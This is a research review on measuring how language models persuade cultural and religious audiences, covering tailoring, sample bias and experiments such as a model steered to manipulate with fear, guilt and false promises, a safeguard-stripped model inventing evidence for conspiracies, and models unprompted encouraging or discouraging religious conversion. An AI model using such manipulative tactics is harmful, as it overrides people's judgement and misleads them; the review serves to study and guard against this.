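# Measuring how well language models persuade specific cultural and religious audiences

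## What is measured when a model persuades a cultural or religious audience

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's opinions in a few minutes of conversation. Researchers measure the shift with randomised experiments, most of which have recruited English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, recruited 76,977 UK adults. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD because the participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Researchers need to measure separately whether a model can adapt its persuasion to another audience and whether adapting it makes the model more persuasive.

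### One appeal in five versions

An appeal to parents to have their daughters vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, could be written in three ways. A generic English version explains that the vaccine prevents most cases, that serious side effects are rare, and that a clinic can give it at the next visit. A Hindi translation makes the same points in the same order. Another version keeps those points but attributes them to a Dr Sunita Sharma and adds a photograph of a woman in a sari and a local proverb.

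A more thorough rewrite replaces the argument. For devout Hindu parents, it might start from dharma, the duty that comes with one's place in life, and present the vaccine as part of a parent's duty to a daughter. For Muslim parents who also speak Hindi, it might start from the Quranic verse that likens saving one life to saving all mankind. The last version is written to address the fear of one mother, who has told the chatbot she is afraid the vaccine causes infertility.

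Cultural tailoring means fitting a message to a group's shared language, symbols, values or norms. Surface tailoring changes visible features, such as language, names, images and idioms, but keeps the same argument. Its simplest form is translation. Deep tailoring changes the argument so that it rests on the group's values, norms or beliefs. Personalisation fits a message to facts about one individual, such as age, party, personality or, here, a stated worry. The Hindi translation suits both Hindu and Muslim families, but the deep versions do not, so testing a model in a new language does not by itself test it on a new culture or faith.

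The distinction between surface and deep structure comes from public health. In *Cultural sensitivity in public health*, Resnicow and colleagues (1999) described surface structure as the match between a programme and the observable traits of its audience: the people, places, language, music, food and clothing they know. Deep structure covered the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the health behaviour. They expected surface features to make a message acceptable and deep ones to make it matter to the audience. In the encyclopedia article *Ethnicity and Health*, Braithwaite and Resnicow went further and wrote that deep structure "determines program impact", though they acknowledged that controlled trials of this hypothesis were missing.

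The line is also hard to draw. *Case of Paradoxical Cultural Sensitivity*, a study of web pages about the HPV vaccine in Israel, counts the relevance of the recommended behaviour to the audience as a surface dimension, though showing relevance will usually take an argument. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* (Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 sources of guidance on adapting health programmes and found broad agreement on definitions but gaps in how to put some of the concepts into practice.

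Fields also use these terms differently. In *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008), "tailoring" means communication individualised for its receiver, which is personalisation in the sense above. Some messages could fit either category. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) gives the example of a reply about vaccine side effects built around the user's strong support for the military. This is personalisation if the user has stated that opinion, but cultural tailoring if the model infers it from what people of the user's background tend to think, in which case it may be wrong about this user.

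### How an experiment measures persuasion

The procedure in the 2025 experiments is typical. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random either to a conversation with a model that had instructions to argue for a set position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards the participants rated the statements again. Because chance decides who goes into which group, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, religion and everything else, which leaves the conversation as the explanation for any gap too large to be luck. That gap is the persuasive effect, the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to a persuasive message or conversation and a control group:

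persuasive effect = mean(treated) − mean(control)

If the treated group ends at an average of 61 and the control group at 50, the effect is 11 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This figure is the average movement along a scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

When the outcome is yes or no, a percentage point does represent one person in every hundred. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models urge UK adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, or about 20 extra signatures per 100 people. Across the conditions tested, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were not significantly correlated (r = 0.05 in one experiment, 0.18 in the other). Instructing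 the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a modest correlation could have gone undetected, but the result is reason enough to state which outcome was measured when quoting a persuasive effect.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial with parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, used two control groups. One received no message about the HPV vaccine, and the other read government vaccination material for at least three minutes. Comparison with the first group measures the full effect of the chatbot conversation, while comparison with the second measures only the chatbot's effect beyond that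 of material health services already hand out.

A locale is a country or region together with the language used for testing there, so Hindi in India and English in India are two locales. Comparing results between locales also requires measurement invariance, which means that a survey question measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. Suppose a model moves people 10 points in one locale and 5 in another. If people in the second locale avoid the ends of the scale out of politeness, the smaller number could reflect the same change of mind.

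### The tailoring gain

A large persuasive effect in Delhi does not show that the model used anything about Delhi. For that one needs the tailoring gain, the extra persuasive effect of a message fitted to an audience over an otherwise equal message that is not fitted to it:

tailoring gain = mean(fitted message) − mean(equal unfitted message)

The two quantities can come apart completely, as these invented numbers show for average support for vaccination on a 0 to 100 scale.

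| Invented example | Control group | Unfitted message | Fitted message | Persuasive effect of fitted message | Tailoring gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | 62 | 12 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 51 | 1 | 6 |

Model A persuades well with either message, and cultural fit adds nothing. Model B's unfitted message makes people less likely to agree, and fitting it does little more than cancel that effect. A tester who compared only the fitted messages with the control group would call A the better cultural persuader, although cultural fit contributes nothing to its success.

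To isolate the effect of tailoring, Braithwaite and Resnicow advise keeping the scientific content and length identical and varying only how the material conveys that content. This works for surface tailoring, but deep tailoring changes the argument, so the content cannot be identical. The experimenter then has to match the two messages on whatever else might persuade, such as the number of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, while personalisation added 0.43 points on average. If the relationship between claims and persuasion is causal, a tailored message that happened to contain three more facts would show a spurious gain of about 0.90 points, roughly twice the average effect of personalisation.

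Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in a single trial, reported in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*. The participants were 434 women with low literacy in suburban India. Some watched an AI-generated health video in Hindi whose presenter looked like a woman from their community, others watched a different-looking presenter deliver the same script, and a control group watched nothing. On a belief scale from −1 to +1, the women with the familiar-looking presenter improved by 0.12 and those with the other presenter by 0.06. Both groups ended well above the control group. The surface-tailoring gain is therefore about 0.06, or 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It was largest for beliefs that the community reinforces, such as blaming women for infertility, and negligible for understanding vaccines.

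Part of that gain may reflect a negative reaction to a foreign face, because the presenter whom the researchers call neutral looked like a Western woman. A presenter with no marked origin might have narrowed the difference. Both groups also heard the same locally adapted script, which the researchers built from false beliefs reported by health workers in the community, replacing clinical vocabulary with words the women used. The trial therefore measures the effect of the presenter's face but not the effect of adapting the script.

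A study can also find no gain where theory predicts one. Yan (2022), in *Being targeted*, showed 418 Americans a poster urging them to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. One version appealed to the individual ("my life, my health") and the other to the group. Asian Americans, who scored higher on collectivism, responded about equally to both. Among European Americans, attitudes and intention to wear a mask rose significantly only with the group appeal, which theory predicts should suit them less. If Yan had tested only the group poster on Asian Americans, the significant rise would have looked like a success for cultural fit, even though the individual poster did just as well. The study had no group without a poster, so it can compare the two appeals but cannot show how much of the rise either one caused.

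### Writing fitted text, persuading with it, and doing so unasked

Claims that a model is "good at cultural persuasion" often merge three abilities or habits. The most basic is the ability to write text fitted to the audience, such as correct Hindi, a proverb people use, or a verse quoted accurately and applied as believers would apply it. Members of the community can rate this, or researchers can use a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* measures this ability by comparing how well models write replies fitted to a given opinion. A high score is evidence that the text is well fitted. Only an experiment that also tests an unfitted text can measure the tailoring gain, which is how much more the fitted text persuades people.

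Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations, many of them ordinary requests for information or advice with no instruction to persuade. A model judge found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model turns, compared with 63.4% of human replies on Reddit to the same questions. The most common technique was the logical appeal, in 68.9% of turns. Useful advice can hardly avoid giving reasons, so the high overall rate is less alarming than it looks.

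Attempts to persuade are more uneven on religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) rated replies to users interested in converting on a scale from 1 to 7, and counted the two lowest scores as strong discouragement and the two highest as strong encouragement. Grok 4.20 exceeded 20% strong replies for every religion tested. For Buddhism, atheism, Jehovah's Witnesses and some others, at least five of six leading models reached 10%. These rates measure how models behave, not whether any user changed their mind. Similarly, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) scores whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user on harmful topics such as radicalisation, but not whether it succeeds. A comparable cultural test would check whether a model changes its argument, without being told to, when a user writes in Hindi or mentions a mosque.

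Safety researchers make a related distinction between a model's efficacy, which is how far it changes people's beliefs or actions, and its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Neither formula distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count both as persuasion, which covers any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. They define it as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways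 likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulating someone into a vaccination that protects them still wrongs them, because it overrides their judgement. An honest argument can lead to harm if the person lacks a relevant fact, such as a child's allergy. They acknowledge that honest and manipulative persuasion mix in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence and shame the client in the same session.

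Fitting a message to its audience can be part of either rational persuasion or manipulation. On this view, personalisation has little inherent harm, and rational persuasion has to take account of its audience, since sound arguments in a language the listener does not speak do not count. By that standard, honest persuasion in a Hindi-speaking town requires at least the Hindi translation. Quoting a verse that a believer accepts gives the believer a reason to weigh, and one they can dispute with a cleric. Inventing the verse, or hinting that the neighbours will shun a family that refuses, is manipulation, however well it fits the culture.

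Surface tailoring is harder to classify. In the trial by Rani and colleagues, both groups of women heard the same reasons, so better reasons can't explain the larger change among those who saw the familiar-looking presenter. The presenter may have held their attention, so that they gave the argument a fairer hearing, or they may have been readier to believe someone who looked like a neighbour, even though the presenter was not a real person. We can't tell which from the size of the gain.

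Developers of the most capable models have to decide how much persuasive ability is too much. They may set a dangerous-capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or withhold a model. Whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold for persuasion can depend on which audience the developer tested and in which language.

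## Which countries, languages and faiths have been studied

Participants in this research have been mostly British and American. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed this as a gap in earlier work and included India in their experiments.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, worked on two of the largest projects: the study of persuasion levers by Hackenburg and colleagues, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued with Americans for and against conspiracy theories. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025)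 tested chatbots before national elections in three countries, and the chatbots shifted some voting intentions in each.

A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Study | Country | Language | Recruitment panel | People | Topics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion levers | UK | English | Prolific | 42,357 | 707 political issues | Not among the facts used for personalisation |
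| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | UK (issues and charity) | English | Prolific | 6,923 | 10 policies; giving to Save the Children | – |
| Costello and colleagues | US | English | Cint | 3,996 | Conspiracy theories | Religiosity analysed |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | US | English | CloudResearch Connect and Prolific | 2,306 | Harris against Trump | Belief in God recorded |
| Lin and colleagues, Canadian election | Canada | English in published examples | – | 1,530 | Carney against Poilievre | – |
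| Lin and colleagues, Polish election | Poland | Polish | – | 2,118 | Trzaskowski against Nawrocki | – |
| Akbulut and colleagues | UK, US and India | – | Crowd-working platforms | 10,101 | Public policy, finance and health | – |
| Rani and colleagues | India | Hindi | – | 434 | Women's health | – |

Judging by Prolific account numbers, the levers study had 42,357 individual participants, all fluent in English. The usually quoted figure of 76,977 is higher because many people joined more than one of the study's three experiments and were counted each time. Hackenburg and colleagues call the participants a convenience sample, meaning whoever was available on the site, and report that reweighting the sample to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the results. Reweighting can correct for having too few older people, but it can't account for people who speak little English,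 because the entry rules excluded them.

The choice of topics narrows the test further. For most of their list, the researchers collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, named individuals, or were too specific to Britain to mean much in, for example, the United States. This left 384 topics. The filter makes sense for a study meant to generalise, but it also removes the local disputes where cultural knowledge would matter most.

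Religion has been studied the least. Lin and colleagues asked their American participants about belief in God, and Costello and colleagues analysed religiosity. Both questions capture how religious a person is but not which religion they follow, so a devout Baptist and a devout Muslim could give identical answers. A study as large as the levers study could compare faiths at little extra cost, because a religion with only 2% of its participants would still have contributed about 850 people.

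### Conspiracy beliefs among Americans

The conspiracy experiments best illustrate how much a religion measure can reveal in an American sample. Costello and colleagues recruited participants through Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents, and admitted only people on desktop or laptop computers. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

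The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were similar with the ordinary GPT-4o, with a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9. When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to about 4.6 points, while the fall was still 11.0. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 shifted people's beliefs in whichever direction they were instructed to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people assigned to a model instructed to raise it.

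These figures are changes from before to after the conversation. The experiments had no control group because people in earlier studies who chatted with a model about something unrelated hardly changed their minds. The effects were reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

Religiosity showed no reliable link with how much participants' views changed, and neither did race, age or political identity. This evidence is limited, because between 74% and 88% of participants were White, depending on the sample, and the average age in the first two experiments was about 59. The result suggests that more religious Americans respond to a large amount of apparent evidence much as other Americans do. But the models' arguments were not designed to appeal to anyone's faith, so the experiments did not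 test whether an argument built on participants' religion would have changed their views more.

People who trusted AI more did move further in both directions, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust (a measure of the typical spread of scores). Frequent users of AI were harder to move. If trust in AI differs between two countries, the same chatbot could have different effects in them even if culture doesn't affect how people weigh an argument. The gap between the two conditions also varied by conspiracy theory, and participants elsewhere would bring different theories. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job" and 18.3 points for theories about Area 51, the secretive air base in Nevada.

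### The 2025 meta-analysis

Pooling studies doesn't broaden the range of people covered if they all sample the same kinds of people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders. They searched five databases for English-language papers published after December 2022 and up to 22 May 2025. Titles had to contain a form of "persuade" and a term such as "AI" or "GPT".

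The search returned 199 records, or 112 after removing duplicates. To qualify, a study had to compare text from a model with text or speech from humans, use independent groups, measure some form of persuasive effectiveness and report enough statistics to compute a standard effect size. Screening titles and abstracts eliminated 63 records. Of the remaining 49 papers, 38 were excluded for their methods and four lacked the data needed to compute an effect size. The seven studies left had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate estimates.

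On average, models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a pooled difference of g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small. Because g here compares models with humans, a value near zero does not mean that models fail to persuade. Results also varied between studies, and about 76% of the variation in estimates reflected real differences rather than chance.

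Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain that variation by the language model, the topic and whether people held a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors was statistically significant on its own. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with five terms fitted to 12 data points can explain a lot by chance. Checks for unpublished negative results were mixed. One test suggested that small studies were skewing the results, and another found no missing studies.

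The review calls its evidence "overwhelmingly based on WEIRD" and US-centred samples, and advises caution about applying it elsewhere. Every study recruited from an online panel, five through Prolific, one through Lucid and one through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The topics were politics, health, propaganda and a quiz, and only one study personalised its messages. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 708 people on Prolific took the quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to persuade them.

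*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) supplied nearly half of all participants, 8,411 of the 17,422. It includes an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people from Prolific. A chatbot and a video of a human advocate were both persuasive, and the researchers detected no difference between their effects either immediately or five weeks later.

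The search rules add bias by excluding anything written in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish and by depending on the wording of titles. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment run entirely in Hebrew that compares a model with human conversation partners, the comparison Hölbling and colleagues wanted. It appeared two months before the cut-off, but the search could not have found it because its title contains no form of "persuade".

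### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The 2025 average is also based on old models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of its estimates come from single written messages. The expert study tested newer models in conversation, and they were clearly more persuasive than people.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of 10 British policy positions before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. They did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

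One group of human persuaders consisted of the best performers in a tournament that began with 1,154 survey workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the 10 positions themselves and each had about eight hours of paid research time. The top prize was £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations each.

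| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read the AI's instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

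Restricting the AI to human length and speed worked better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

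In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the same firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered again, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

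AI's lead over humans held on all 10 policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers formed from 14 participant traits. Only participants' initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue reliably changed the size of the lead. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one type of British survey-taker. But because the subgroup analysis compares AI with humans, a group that is hard for anyone to persuade could show the same lead as one that is easy to persuade.

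The positions, the charity and the fundraisers were all British, and every participant had to be fluent in English. The study's introduction cites political campaigns on WhatsApp in India and Brazil as a reason why persuasion by text matters, but the experiments did not test those settings. The main advantage may not carry over to them. People reading in a second language, or with little schooling, may not get through 294 words at a time or be persuaded by 37 claims if they cannot follow them, though this is a guess that could be tested.

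The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. This is a serious gap for religious audiences, because the relevant human persuader is often a priest, imam or pastor who has known the family for years.

### Why the samples look alike

The simplest reason is that large experiments need many people who are available when needed. In the expert study, human persuaders and participants had to be online together in four-hour windows, and the researchers wanted about 1,000 completed conversations for each type of human persuader. They recruited the largest samples they could get from Prolific. Both Hackenburg projects also cite evidence that Prolific provides better data than competing sites. About half of Lin and colleagues' American sample also came from Prolific.

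Researchers tend to test new formats first on the same online participant pools. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people. Some talked to a model that maintained that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, others talked to a model with no set position, and a control group recorded their own views. Spoken experiments could include people who read and write with difficulty, whom text experiments miss, but this one recruited its participants from Prolific, an online panel.

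The other research tools also depend on English. The levers study began with a writing test, and used GPT-4o to count factual claims and a version with web search to judge their accuracy. The results correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87 for counting and 0.84 for accuracy. Those correlations may not hold in Hausa or Tamil, so a team working in either language would have to repeat the comparison. It would also have to translate the attitude questions and test them for measurement invariance.

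Studies that measure real behaviour are even harder to repeat in another country. Hackenburg and colleagues used British petitions, such as a Woodland Trust appeal urging governments in the UK to protect trees. Repeating that experiment in Nigeria would require finding Nigerian petitions and organisations willing to receive the signatures.

Ethics approval has the same effect, though it is hard to say how strong it is. Committees at Oxford, MIT and Google DeepMind oversaw most of the studies in the table. Work in another country often needs a second approval under local rules. After using a model to try to mislead participants, Costello and colleagues gave each of them a written warning and then a conversation correcting the false claims. A team working in a new language would have to show that the correction works in that language before exposing anyone to the falsehoods. Committees may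 be even more wary of experiments meant to change people's religious beliefs.

Restricted access to models can explain why particular models have not been tested in particular countries, but it probably does not explain the general absence of Chinese experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, which makes it hard for researchers there to test GPT or Claude. But in most of these experiments, participants type into a page that the researchers run, without opening an account with the developer. Open models are also available. The levers study included several from the Chinese Qwen family, and Lin and colleagues used DeepSeek in Canada and Poland.

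Online samples from poorer countries still tend to overrepresent people who are younger, urban and educated, because joining a typical panel requires a device, a reliable connection, a way to receive payment and enough command of the site's language to find the study. Where the site runs in English, they also overrepresent English speakers. Costello and colleagues allowed only desktops and laptops, to guard against low-quality responses. In a country where most people go online by phone, the same rule would exclude most internet users.

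Two samples from the same country can differ widely, as studies in India show. Akbulut and colleagues recruited Indian participants through crowd-working platforms and reported significant differences from the UK and the US. The trial by Rani and colleagues included women with low literacy, few of whom would use such platforms. Neither sample can represent the other, and an average from online workers is weak evidence about people in the villages and towns where a health campaign would do most of its work.

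A highly educated online sample in India may understate a persuasive chatbot's effect on the wider population. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated participants were persuaded slightly less, by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of education. That link was weak, however, and the participants were American, so it may not hold in India.

### Experiments outside the usual countries

Besides English, these experiments used Polish, Hebrew and Hindi. The largest of the non-English experiments concerned the Polish election, and its researchers instructed the model to converse in a set language. It tests whether chatbots can persuade in a language other than English, but it is a weaker test of cultural distance because Poland is itself an industrialised European democracy. It is also hard to compare with the American experiment, because the two differ in country, language, candidates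 and some of the models.

The Hebrew experiment covered everyday policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. It compared free conversation with a model, free conversation with another person, and messages a model had written in advance. This helps check whether conversation persuades more than a fixed message in Hebrew, as studies have found in English. The experiment did not vary how well the messages fit an Israeli or Jewish audience, so it can't measure how much tailoring increases persuasion.

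None of the samples in the table comes from Africa, the Arab world, Latin America, South-East Asia or China. Trials may well exist in those regions, particularly trials of health chatbots, which often appear in medical journals and in local languages. A review that followed Hölbling and colleagues' search rules would miss many of them. A search of public health and AI research in a region's main languages would be worthwhile before concluding that the region is untested.

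The gap in religion is easier to establish because it exists even in the countries researchers have studied most. Britain and the United States have large Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and evangelical Christian communities, and some of their members are surely among the tens of thousands of people in these samples, but the reported analyses do not compare them. Researchers could begin to fill this gap while still using Prolific, by asking participants their faith and how often they practise it, and by recruiting enough people of each faith to compare.

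## The case for testing persuasion separately in each culture

The evidence on persuasion is mostly British and American, so a developer releasing a model in India has to decide whether it applies there. Several research teams argue that developers should not assume it does, and should test a model in each place where people will use it. The main study supporting this view is the three-country study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

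### The argument against generalising

A model's persuasive effect depends partly on what the people in the conversation already believe, whom they trust, and how used they are to chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that it involves two parties, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. On this account, an experiment in Leeds measures a model's effect on people in Leeds. Applying the result in Lucknow requires a separate reason to think that people there respond in the same way, which more data from Leeds can't provide.

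Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, object that research on WEIRD samples assumes "a universal AI experience". They suggest that Japanese religious traditions, some of which attribute spirit to objects, may make people more inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike, while Western traditions tend to separate people from machines more strictly. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, make a similar argument about false news. Singaporeans trust their institutions more than Americans or Indians do, and Indians worry more than most about what they receive through WhatsApp. People in each country may therefore respond differently to a chatbot's correction.

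A model's writing style can also change with the language. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), GPT-5 mini's Japanese replies were rated significantly more formal and polite than its English ones. A test run only in English would leave out both Japanese readers and the text they would read.

Skipping a necessary test can also do more harm than running an unnecessary one. If a developer tests in India and finds the same effect as in Britain, it has wasted some money. If it skips the test and the effect is larger in India, people there are harmed and the developer may never learn of it. Holders of this view therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to generalise. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) says that manipulation varies heavily by topic, culture and context, and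 that the company has added a capability level for it to its safety framework.

Not knowing whether cultures differ in how they respond to persuasion is reason enough to test each one separately. Evidence of a real difference would make the case much stronger, and Akbulut and colleagues believe they have found it.

### The Google DeepMind study, step by step

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

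Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions of roughly equal size.

Under both explicit and non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. Under explicit steering, it was instructed to pursue that goal with manipulative cues. The eight cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. Under non-explicit steering, its instructions did not mention the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Conversations in both conditions lasted at least five exchanges. The control group turned over information cards instead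 of having a conversation. Because the cards also favoured one side, the results measure only how much more persuasive the AI was than short written arguments.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

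Participants then made two decisions. The first was whether to commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second was whether to put part of their bonus towards a donation to a campaign group, an investment, or a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 316 of 644 people who talked to the explicitly steered model strengthened their belief (49%), compared with 99 of 588 who read cards (17%). The odds of strengthening were 0.96 (316 to 328) in the first group and 0.20 (99 to 489) in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

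| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Public policy | Belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Public policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
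| Finance | Belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Invested bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
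| Health | Paid for trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The AI was far more effective in finance than in health, where the model that was not explicitly steered strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This is partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Among people who read them and were neutral or already leaned that way, 58% strengthened their belief.

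A model judge looked for manipulative cues in the policy conversations and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Although the rate was more than three times as high under explicit steering, there was no detectable difference in any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging an out-group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

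### Differences between the three countries

For each of the 12 combinations of subject and outcome, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the share of people showing the outcome depended on the country. It did in every case. They then compared the countries in pairs. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12, going by the listed p-values. (The paper's text counts nine non-significant results out of 14, but there are only 12 comparisons of this kind.)

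In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. Oddly, Indian participants in both the policy and health experiments were more likely to make a commitment, in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the results "demonstrate the necessity of testing" in the places where an AI system may operate.

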